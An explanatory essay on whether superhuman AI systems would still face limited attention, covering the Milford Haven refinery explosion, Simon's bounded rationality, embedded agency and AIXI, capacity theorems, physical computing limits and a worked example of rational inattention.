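# Whether superhuman AI systems would still have limited attention

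## What does it mean for an agent to have limited attention?

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses what to do, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a trading program. Its attention is limited when it can't sense, remember and think through everything relevant to its choices in time. It then follows some matters closely, others loosely, and most not at all. Human attention is limited in this way. People disagree about whether the same would be true of superhuman AI, meaning systems that outperform the best people at most intellectual work, and the answer depends partly on what the limit is.

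Attention here means the share of an agent's limited sensing, memory and computing that goes to one matter rather than another. The word has a technical sense in machine learning, where it refers to a calculation in transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models. For each piece of text in its input, a transformer computes how much weight to give the other pieces and combines them using those weights. It can do this flawlessly over its whole input and still miss a fire in the next room, because the input contains no information about the fire. Attention in the everyday sense also includes whether the agent senses the fire at all.

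### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires struck the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in roughly the last eleven minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or a little under five seconds per alarm for each operator if they split the work perfectly.

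The alarms were one cause among several. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the case, also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, a plant modification made without assessing its consequences, and control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. According to the summary, the sheer number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

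So a faster reader of alarms would not necessarily have saved the refinery. The valve reading was false, and an operator who cleared all 275 alarms on time would still have started from a wrong belief about the plant. Spare time would probably have given the operator a chance to compare that reading with the rest of the plant's behavior and notice that the two did not fit. The flood of alarms used up that time, and the poor graphics made the comparison harder. Limited attention often causes harm in this way, when an agent has the information in front of it but never puts it together.

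### Simon on rationality and attention

The social scientist Herbert Simon put limits of this kind into the theory of rational choice. Economists of his day worked with an "economic man" who knows his surroundings clearly and in great detail, has stable and well-ordered preferences, and can calculate which available action best satisfies them. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace this figure with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He treated a limit on computing much like a limit on running speed, as a fact about the organism that determines what it can do and belongs in the definition of the problem alongside facts about the outside world.

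One of his examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Economic man would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000. But offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. A rule that sorts offers into "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory" is then sensible, and it spares him from ranking every price he might get.

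The same simplification also guides the chooser's search for information. Simon's procedure begins with a rough idea of which actions lead to which outcomes. The chooser picks out the satisfactory outcomes, gathers more information only about the actions that might lead to them, and stops when he finds an action whose possible results are all satisfactory. In chess, Simon estimated, there are about 10²⁴ legal variations over sixteen moves, eight by each player. Following roughly this procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two middle-game positions. A machine that checked a thousand trillion variations every second would need about thirty years for the full set. Since each further move multiplies the total by about thirty, a machine thirty times as fast would get only one move deeper in the same time. Simon did not claim that his procedure always finds the best move,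 or even that a satisfactory move always exists. It works when a player can recognise a good part of the won positions as clearly won, which depends on the game as well as the player.

In a 1956 paper, Herbert Simon argued that organisms generally "satisfice" (settle for good enough) rather than optimise, and that they can get by with simple ways of choosing because of features of the environments they live in. He called this outlook bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in print in 1957. It means deciding as well as limited information, time and computing allow.

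Simon later wrote, in a 1971 essay on how to design organisations, that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of how firms direct their members' attention, opens with this remark. *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015), a Conversable Economist blog post that reprints long passages of the essay, gives the reasoning behind it. Simon's neighbours had bought their daughter a pair of rabbits, and soon the neighbourhood was full of them. He wrote that whether a place is rich in rabbits "is a relative matter", because it depends on how much lettuce there is. A world with many rabbits for its lettuce is short of lettuce, and information uses up attention in the same way. When information grows and attention does not, somebody has to decide which information to ignore, a problem that economists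 later formalised under the name rational inattention.

Simon concluded that a computer, or a new department, relieves the rest of an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. By that standard, the alarm system at Milford Haven added to the operators' load in the minutes when they most needed relief.

### Embedded agents, capacity and load

Simon was writing about people and firms. The more general claim is that an agent's limits come from its position in the world, rather than from having a small, slow brain that better hardware could fix. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every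 other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is "playing real life". She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, has no screen or controller separating her from them, and can change her own workings, for better or worse. She is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot keep an accurate and detailed model of it in her mind.

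Much of the standard theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei. The best-known ideal is AIXI, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and every system that anyone could build, including a superhuman AI, is in Emmy's position.

How much an embedded agent can follow depends first on its capacity, which is how much information it can take in, store and process in a given time. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski et al., 2025), a theoretical paper on machines that keep learning, models the agent as a computation that the environment itself carries out. Earlier experiments capped the agent's memory by hand, but in this model the agent is limited because the environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it. In this setting,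 any such agent that ever stops learning also does worse than it could have.

Whether an agent is short of attention depends on its load, which is the rate at which relevant things change divided by the rate at which the agent can process them. An agent can therefore be smaller than the world without being overwhelmed by it. A thermostat, for example, has almost no capacity but is never short of attention, because it only has to track one temperature.

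A driver might be on a street where something worth checking (a side road, a parked van, a crossing) turns up every 25 metres, and might need one second to check each. At 50 km/h she reaches a new one every 1.8 seconds, so her load, the time she needs divided by the time she has, is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, and she keeps up easily. At 100 km/h she has only 0.9 seconds for each, so her load is 1.1 and she starts to miss things. A learner who needs two seconds per check also has a load of 1.1 on the same street at 50 km/h. The numbers are made up, but with any numbers the load rises with speed and with the time each check takes. How demanding the street is therefore depends on who is driving and how fast, just as, for Simon, whether a place is rich in rabbits depends on how much lettuce it has.

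Only relevant information counts towards load under that definition. The street also has number plates, shop signs and leaves, but they don't add to the driver's load because they don't affect whether she gets home safely. The number plates would add to the load of a traffic warden on the same street, who has to read them. A modest average load can also hide moments of overload. A driver with an average load of 0.56 is still overloaded when a van, a cyclist and a child all appear in the same second. The operators at Milford Haven may well have had a modest load over the whole year, but their load in the last eleven minutes mattered more.

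### Three positions

Load is a fraction, so increasing its denominator reduces it. Some people therefore think that enough computing power would remove the limit in practice, even if some limit remains in theory. A machine that checked each hazard in a millisecond would drive that street with a load below a thousandth. AI systems could also add capacity in ways that people can't. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel points out that they "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved" as humans cannot. If one operator cannot watch 275 alarms, 275 copies can watch one each. Patel gives his picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right, and it is about future firms, so it would take a further argument to conclude that AI systems would not have limited attention.

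The opposing view is that the demands on an agent's attention grow along with its capacity. The big world hypothesis, which the computer scientists Javed and Sutton put forward in 2024, holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent, and stays so as computing power grows. One reason is that other agents get the same computers, and what they do with them is part of what there is to follow. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent in a big world, which cannot store everything and so must take in, keep and discard the right things. Small here is relative to the task, so even a data centre is small if its task is big enough.

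Writers who hold this second view often add a separate claim, that some things stay unpredictable however much attention they get. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it makes large-scale motion unpredictable, "even with arbitrarily high intelligence". Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*, an article about prediction in national security, extends the doubt to "computers of any level of power", first because the data are often missing, as with North Korea, which gives outsiders little to go on. Neither problem is strictly a shortage of attention, since an agent could devote its whole capacity to one turbulent fluid or one closed country and still fail to forecast it. But both, like overload, leave the agent having to act on a partly wrong picture of the world.

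Some people accept this limit but doubt that it matters much. A capable agent can adjust as it goes, leave a margin for error, and avoid what it cannot follow. The driver with a load of 1.1, for example, can simply slow down. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued that people with a trustworthy question-answering AI would ask it for plans instead of predictions of unpredictable things, and that it would come up with plans that do not depend on such predictions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a forum post on the same dispute, accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligent system could do but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity.

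This is the hardest of the three to dismiss, and Milford Haven provides evidence on both sides. The operators could have cut their load by shutting the unit down, but HSE found that the attempt to keep it running went on too long. Knowing when to back off also takes attention, and an overloaded agent has little left. It is unclear whether a far more capable system would judge that moment better. More speed does not obviously settle the question, because the system may be running a faster plant.

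### Why the answer matters

How far machines could surpass people at a task is limited by what researchers call headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. AI Impacts notes in its wiki that people might not be at much of a disadvantage against a superhuman system if they were already near the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI tools, but would be at a serious disadvantage if they were far below it on important skills. The ceiling is low for predictions that chaos makes impossible for any mind. But as the LessWrong commenter objected, a system that cannot know everything may still have ample headroom above humans.

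Limited attention also matters because overload can cause accidents. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that want the wrong things, but overload helped cause the explosion at Milford Haven, which nobody wanted. The question is whether it would also contribute to accidents in systems far more capable than human experts. If more computing power removes the limit, overload at refineries is a human problem that automation will solve. If the limit persists relative to the job, giving a more capable system a larger job could recreate the overload at a larger scale, with more depending on each thing the system misses. An AI that handled a thousand alarms a second would do better than two people at one panel, but that would be little evidence of safety if the same AI ran every refinery in a country, all of them trading with automated firms elsewhere.

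## Can an agent hold a complete model of a world that contains it?

An agent with a complete model of its world could work out exactly where each of its possible actions would lead. It would never have to choose what to attend to, because it could follow everything. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's proposed ideal agent, comes close to this, and how it chooses actions shows what an agent inside the world lacks.

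### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI assumes that some computer program generates these replies. It does not know which program, so it starts with all of them. On each turn it goes through four steps:

1. It discards every program that would have answered its past actions with different observations and rewards from the ones it received.
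2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. For every way of acting between now and some final turn, it adds up the rewards that the remaining programs predict, in proportion to their weights.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total.

Suppose only two programs survive the first step. Pressing a button brings a reward of 1 in the first, which is 10 bits long, and nothing in the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from pressing the button.

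AIXI's list of programs is endless, and some of them never finish running. Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that a real machine built to this design would compute forever and never act. That alone is not a strong objection to the theory, since physicists learn a lot from frictionless planes. Demski and Garrabrant object in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI gives a meaning to "rational" only by making the agent far bigger than the thing it reasons about. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside her world, and argue that an agent in Emmy's position faces problems of a different kind.

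AIXI is also separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can change how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the body. A real machine's memory is part of its environment, and Orseau and Ring warn that an agent unaware of this may behave very riskily.

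### Why a complete model does not fit

Demski and Garrabrant give the basic argument in *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of their series on how an agent can represent its surroundings. The chapter is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. It argues that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", using the example of an agent called Emmy, who is part of the world she models. If her model covers the world in every detail, it must cover every detail of Emmy, including the model itself. Her model of herself would then have to be as big as she is, leaving no room for a model of anything else.

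Suppose a toy world consists of ten on/off switches, three of which make up the agent. The world can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, but the agent can be in only 2³ = 8. If the agent tries to record the state of the whole world, an average of 128 world states must share each setting of its switches, and it cannot tell them apart. If it leaves itself out and records only the other seven switches, an average of 16 states still share each setting. Adding switches to the agent narrows the gap, but even an agent of nine switches has only 512 settings for 1,024 states. Only an agent made up of all ten switches would have a setting for every state of the world.

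A second difficulty would remain even if the model did fit. The model is part of the world, so it can change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, while the builders look at the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else. Any map she draws will be wrong, however much she knows about roads.

### When the true world is missing from the hypotheses

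A mind too small for an exact model might still learn well from approximate ones. In the standard Bayesian account of learning, the learner gives each hypothesis in a set a probability, then raises or lowers those probabilities as observations come in. Most of the guarantees for this method assume realizability, which means that the true world is in the set and has a probability above zero. Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis, so this assumption fails for her.

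A Bayesian learner has one guarantee even if none of its hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis begins with probability p, the learner's total prediction loss never exceeds that hypothesis's loss by more than log(1/p). The loss here is a logarithmic score, which penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to what then happens. With 1,024 hypotheses that start out equally likely, the learner falls at most 10 bits behind the best one, however long it runs. Its predictions may still be poor if every hypothesis predicts poorly.

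Suppose a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, when heads are twelve ahead, the odds are about 130 to 1, and the learner is more than 99% sure of something false. Over a long run of fair flips, the lead keeps shifting between heads and tails, so the learner becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and never settles. Demski and Garrabrant list this endless swinging among the possible consequences of losing realizability. The learner's probabilities may also fail to match actual frequencies, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly off.

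AIXI considers every computable world, but its own choices are harder to compute than any of those worlds, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains AIXI. According to MIRI, the proofs that AIXI acts well all assume some form of realizability, meaning that the true world is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, only the guarantee about AIXI's predictions still holds.

Several researchers have tried to make AIXI part of the world it models. The most direct way is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter studied this version, which they call joint AIXI, in about the simplest environment there is, one that echoes back the agent's last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the echo, although a person would notice it at once. The proof assumes that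 an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found that rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to one lets it learn any environment without randomness. Whether this also works for random environments is an open question.

A more thorough solution uses a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. Ordinary oracles cannot answer questions about machines that use the same oracle, because such a machine could ask what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random in exactly those cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to design an idealised agent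 whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. Because the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even when other agents in that universe are learning too.

So an agent can include itself in its own model without contradiction, and self-reference alone does not rule out a complete model. But the agents in these constructions need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the "main (serious) limitation" of AIXI with a reflective oracle, though they note that an algorithm can approximate such an agent more closely the longer it runs. The problem of size remains for any agent that has to stop computing and act.

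### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues start from that problem in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025). They describe a kind of world they call a universal-local environment. It is universal because it can carry out any computation, given enough space and time, and local because the same rule applies everywhere and each small piece changes only according to its immediate surroundings.

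Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells. Each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead requires the present colours of the 3 × 3 block centred on it. Two steps ahead requires a 5 × 5 block, and a hundred steps ahead requires 201 × 201, or 40,401 cells. Patterns in this grid can work as a general-purpose computer, so in principle a pattern could be an agent.

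The agent in this model is a patch of cells. Some take input from outside, some give output, and the rest hold its internal state, or memory. The grid's rule does all the agent's computing. If the agent fills a square of 100 × 100 cells, the state of that square 100 steps from now can depend on the current state of a 300 × 300 square, which is nine times the agent's size. The ratio grows the further ahead the agent looks. To be certain even of its own future, the agent would need to keep track of more cells than it has.

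Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent's behaviour is limited by what its internal cells can hold. An agent with three internal cells has eight internal states, so without new input it must return to an earlier state within eight steps, and it can never produce a pattern that takes nine steps to repeat. They add two limits that bear on attention. An agent has a minimum size, so it cannot sense the grid at its finest grain. The grid may also need several steps to carry out one step of the agent's thinking, and the world changes during those steps, which raises the agent's load.

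### What the theorems prove

An agent's inability to do some things matters only if one of those things is worth doing. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the limit to performance through a quantity they call interactivity. It is based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. An agent's interactivity is the complexity of its future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour when the program is also given the record of the agent's past.

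If, for example, the shortest program for an agent's next thousand moves is 500 bits long, but only 100 bits long given the record of its past, the agent's interactivity is 400 bits. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its future is simple even without the record. An agent that acts at random also scores about zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent has to behave in complicated ways that follow from its experience.

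Their Theorem 1 gives upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity an agent can reach, and both depend on the agent's capacity. The upper bound holds because a finite machine cannot generate behaviour much more complex than itself. The proof of the lower bound describes an agent that uses part of its memory to store its history and the rest to search possible futures for the best one. An agent can therefore always use more capacity, and never has enough to reach the highest possible score.

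Theorem 2 concerns a practical version of the measure, which compares two copies of the agent's predictor. One copy is frozen and the other keeps learning, and the score is how much smaller the learner's errors are. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that capacity limits an agent seeking a high score, and that an agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because when the learner stops, the two copies are identical and the score is zero.

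The theorems therefore have little bearing on agents with ordinary goals. A thermostat doesn't need to learn. An agent that runs a warehouse might reach a point where further learning doesn't help it ship more parcels, and Theorem 2 doesn't rule that out. Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures an agent's capability for continual adaptation, though they call this proposal speculative and philosophical. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that earns reward. Even if that is right, it would not show that a given job demands much interactivity. Whether most real jobs do is a separate question, which the big world hypothesis is one attempt to answer.

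The paper's experiment is also narrow, and it included no outside world. At each step a policy network, which chooses actions, received its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one. A linear predictor tried to forecast these actions, learning as it went. The researchers trained the policy to produce actions that a frozen copy of the predictor would get wrong and a copy that kept learning would get right.

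The experiment compared two kinds of policy network. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds. A ReLU network also sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more kinds of function. The ReLU network failed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network kept its score up by producing a wave that changed over time. Making it wider raised the score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot.

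The gain from larger linear networks fits Theorem 1. The ReLU network probably failed more because of training methods than because of the size of the world. The networks had at most four layers, and the training method is prone to instability, which the researchers say could partly explain the difference. The result is not a good basis for forecasts about superhuman systems.

### Strong predictors must be complex

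Theorem 2 depends on an unusual goal, but an older result concerns prediction alone. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a simple program could be good at predicting every sequence up to some level of difficulty. He made the task as easy as he could. The predictor guesses each digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s after seeing all the earlier ones. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first.

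Simple predictors can succeed on some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 succeeds on any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with 0s forever. But no predictor succeeds on every sequence, and Legg's proof of this uses the same trick the road builders used. For any predictor, there is a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is wrong at every step. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions.

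A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Otherwise, the sequence it fails to learn would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. The same reasoning applies to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

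How much this matters for real agents depends on another result in the same paper. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are also extremely slow to generate. If some program can produce the nth symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps (for all n beyond some point), then one short, fixed predictor can learn the sequence. This predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts with the first one whose output matches the symbols seen so far. Any process that follows a computable rule and delivers its symbols at a steady pace easily meets this condition. But the simple predictor is impractically slow. After 199 symbols, it may need about 2⁴⁰⁰ (roughly 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) steps to guess the next one.

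### How large the numbers get

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a physical system can change from one distinct state to another, in proportion to the system's energy. Lloyd applied this limit to the energy of all that matter and multiplied by the age of the universe. By a similar argument about entropy, the matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can also store information, the figure rises to about 10¹²⁰ bits, though Lloyd cautions that an accurate count requires a full quantum theory of gravity.

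So the short universal predictor, after only 199 symbols, could need more steps than the universe has had time for. Any system of 400 on/off parts, such as a power network with 400 switches, has the same number of possible states, 2⁴⁰⁰. Checking them all at one operation per state would take more operations than Lloyd's total. Storing one bit about each state would use up the 10⁹⁰ bits with only about 299 parts.

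Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that no computer can process more than about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of its mass. At one bit per state, a one-kilogram computer running at this limit could list all the states of a system of 191 two-state parts in a year. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need about 10³⁸ years for 400 such parts, while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

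These physical limits are far above anything that exists, so superhuman systems have enormous room to grow. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the computers ever built had performed around 10³¹ operations by about 2001, enough to list every combined state of a system with 103 two-state parts. But more computing power helps little when the method is to check every state. Each doubling adds only one part to the system that can be checked, and a billionfold increase adds about thirty.

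An agent can often model a system without checking every state. A program that adds two 200-bit numbers has 400 input bits and so about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible inputs. A laptop can add any of these pairs correctly because one short rule covers every case. A huge number of states therefore does not by itself make a system hard to model. The difficulty comes when no short rule covers the states, or when the agent does not know the rule.

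### Fractals and short descriptions

A reader of *Embedded Agency* on the forum LessWrong objected to the claim that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. Many fractals contain exact smaller copies of themselves, the reader argued, so an agent could in principle contain a perfect image of a world bigger than itself. Another reader replied that this works only with infinitely many points. Every whole number can be paired with its double, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. A finite set, such as ten switches, cannot be paired with only part of itself in this way, and real computers have finite memory.

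That answer deals with detailed pictures of the world, but a model can also be a description, and a whole can have a shorter description than one of its parts. "All the 1,000-digit numbers" completely describes a very long list, while a typical number on the list takes about 1,000 digits to write down. Similarly, a world might have short laws and a simple beginning. An agent inside it could write down both, and the description would cover everything that ever happens there, including the agent. This is not paradoxical, just as it is not paradoxical for a program to print its own full text, which programmers have long known how to make programs do.

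MIRI's chapter acknowledges that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and starting conditions but still be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, but that does not help the 100 × 100 agent keep up with 90,000 cells. Lloyd interprets his figures for our universe as the minimum number of bits and operations a quantum computer would need to simulate it accurately. A computer that was only a small part of the universe would not have that many.

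### Coarse models

An agent may not need to work out every consequence. Astronomers predict eclipses decades ahead without tracking the Moon's individual atoms. In a 1962 essay on complex systems, Herbert Simon gave a general reason why such shortcuts are so common. He argued that many systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups, with strong, fast interactions within each group and weak, slow ones between groups. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions inside them, the desks in one room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to even out. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature at one desk can therefore use a single temperature for each of the other rooms.

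The savings are enormous. Suppose an agent is unsure which state a system of 400 on/off parts is in, and wants to be able to work out the probability of every one. How many numbers it has to store depends on which parts affect one another:

| How the 400 parts are linked | Numbers to store |
|---|---|
| Each part independent of the others | 400 |
| 40 separate groups of ten | 40,920 |
| 20 separate groups of twenty | about 21 million |
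| Every part linked to every other, with no pattern | about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

A phone could hold the first three. But real groups are only nearly separate, so treating them as fully separate gives slightly wrong answers. The errors can grow with time or when something strengthens the links between groups, as when a fire spreads from one unit of a plant to the next. A coarse model can also be wrong from the start. The control panel at the Milford Haven refinery, a coarse model of the plant, showed a shut valve as open.

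MIRI's chapter describes the resulting problem as moving between levels of accuracy. An agent with limited computing power has to use its less accurate models most of the time and decide when to switch to a more accurate one. The models may contradict each other. This may be harmless, since the coarse one is known to be approximate, or it may be a sign that one of them is seriously wrong. Deciding when to look closer takes attention, so an agent with excellent models at every level can still fail to switch when it should.

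### Exact and adequate models

The claim about exact models holds in a narrower form than the one about heads and agents. An agent may be able to hold an exact description of a world that contains it. But with finite capacity, it can't keep an exact, detailed account of everything in that world and work out what will happen before it happens, unless the world is so regular that shortcuts exist for all of it. Adding computing power does not change this, because the added computers are also part of the world.

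None of these results implies that an embedded agent cannot have an adequate model. The theorems of Lewandowski and colleagues concern interactivity. Legg's theorem concerns predictors that must cope with every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them, and 2⁴⁰⁰ matters only when a system has no structure to exploit. Whether a model is adequate depends on the task and on how much error is acceptable. Small computers are already adequate for adding numbers or predicting eclipses. For a refinery, a market or a war, adequacy depends on how strongly the parts affect one another and how quickly things change compared with the agent, and more computing power may well make an inadequate model adequate.

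## How should an agent with limited capacity decide what to ignore?

The theory of rational inattention, which began with Christopher Sims's *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), offers one way to divide a limited capacity. Sims described a decision-maker whose actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel that carries information at a limited rate, like a telephone line. Even if all the information is free and in plain view, she has to choose which part of it to send through the channel.

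### Mutual information

Sims took his measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures uncertainty in bits. Not knowing which one of eight equally likely things is true is 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the true one. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, a perfect indicator light gives 1 bit of information about it. A light that is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits, and a light that is right half the time gives none.

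The theory applies this measure to the agent's actions and the state of the world. If a shop manager changes her price whenever her costs change, her prices carry a lot of information about her costs, whereas a price that never changes carries none. The more closely her actions fit the state of the world, the more information she must have processed to choose them.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, give the standard form of the problem. The agent doesn't know the state of the world, x, but has beliefs about how likely each state is. It will take an action y, with a payoff U(y, x). It chooses how likely it is to take each action in each state, so as to maximise

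expected U(y, x) − λ × I(y; x)

Here I(y; x) is the mutual information between action and state, and λ is the penalty per unit of information. The only constraint is that the choice must be consistent with the agent's beliefs about how likely each state is. Sims's original version instead set a fixed limit on I. In a one-off decision, the two versions have the same solutions because every limit corresponds to some value of λ.

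### A worked example

An agent has to estimate four independent quantities, each with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) around a known average. Their variances are 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. The agent's loss is the sum of its squared errors. If it ignores a quantity and guesses the average, its expected loss on that quantity equals the variance, so ignoring all four gives an expected loss of 21.25. Because the quantities are Gaussian, each bit of capacity used on one of them cuts its expected squared error to a quarter.

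Suppose the agent has 3 bits. The first bit helps most on the first quantity, where it cuts the error from 16 to 4. A second bit there would cut the error by another 3, as would a first bit on the second quantity. A first bit on the third quantity would cut it by only 0.75. The best split is therefore two bits for the first quantity, one for the second and none for the other two, which leaves a total error of 3.25. An even split of 0.75 bits each would leave about 7.5, and using all 3 bits on the most variable quantity would leave 5.5.

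| Variance | Bits (of 3) | Error | Bits (of 6) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 3 | 3.25 | 6 | 1 |

Information theorists call this solution reverse water-filling. A small amount of extra information about a quantity reduces its error in proportion to its current error, so the agent should always use the next fraction of a bit on the quantity with the largest error. This brings the largest errors down to a common level. Quantities whose errors started below that level get no attention at all, because even a little information about them would reduce error more if it were about something else.

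Maćkowiak and colleagues derive the same cut-off for a manager who sets a price while her market shifts. The share of the uncertainty that she should remove is

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the market condition, a is how strongly the best price depends on it, and r is how much a pricing mistake costs. If r and a are both 1 and λ is 2, the four variances above give shares of 15/16, 3/4, 0 and 0, which is the 3-bit split again. (The formula uses natural logarithms, so λ is the price of about 1.44 bits.)

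With 6 bits, the best split is 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the total error falls to 1. With 10 bits it would fall to 0.25. Extra capacity therefore reduces error quickly if the list of things worth following stays fixed, which supports the view that enough computing power would remove the limit in practice. But if the agent gets 6 bits and the list also doubles, with two quantities of each variance, each set of four gets 3 bits, and the agent tracks every quantity with the same error as at the start. The list might well grow in this way if, for example, rivals acquire faster computers at the same time.

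With a fixed capacity, how accurately an agent tracks one quantity also depends on unrelated quantities. Suppose that, in the 3-bit case, the variance of the third quantity jumps from 1 to 64. The best allocation now gives it 2 bits, the first quantity 1 bit, and the second none. The errors on the first and second quantities each rise from 1 to 4, although neither quantity has changed. An agent that could buy more information at the old price would have bought 3 more bits and kept both errors at 1. The review describes a model of financial contagion, by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque, that works in the same way. When one market becomes volatile, investors with fixed capacity shift attention to it from an unrelated market. They become less certain about the unrelated market, and its prices fall.

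So it matters whether an agent can get more capacity quickly, as well as how much it has. A company might rent more computers within minutes for an AI system that runs in a data centre. A robot that relies on its onboard chip, like the operators at Milford Haven, has to manage with the capacity it already has.

### What counts as one thing to watch

The four quantities in the example were separate, but an agent can often choose what to treat as a single quantity. If the best price depends only on the sum of two costs, the manager should track only the sum. If she sells two products that customers readily swap for each other, the difference between their prices matters most, and when information takes enough effort to process, she will follow only what bears on that difference. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that an agent can split even complicated problems like these into independent parts,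 then divide its capacity among them by reverse water-filling. Simon's near-decomposability simplifies a world according to the world's own structure, while rational inattention simplifies it according to what the agent needs to decide, so two agents with different decisions to make may reasonably hold quite different models of the same world.

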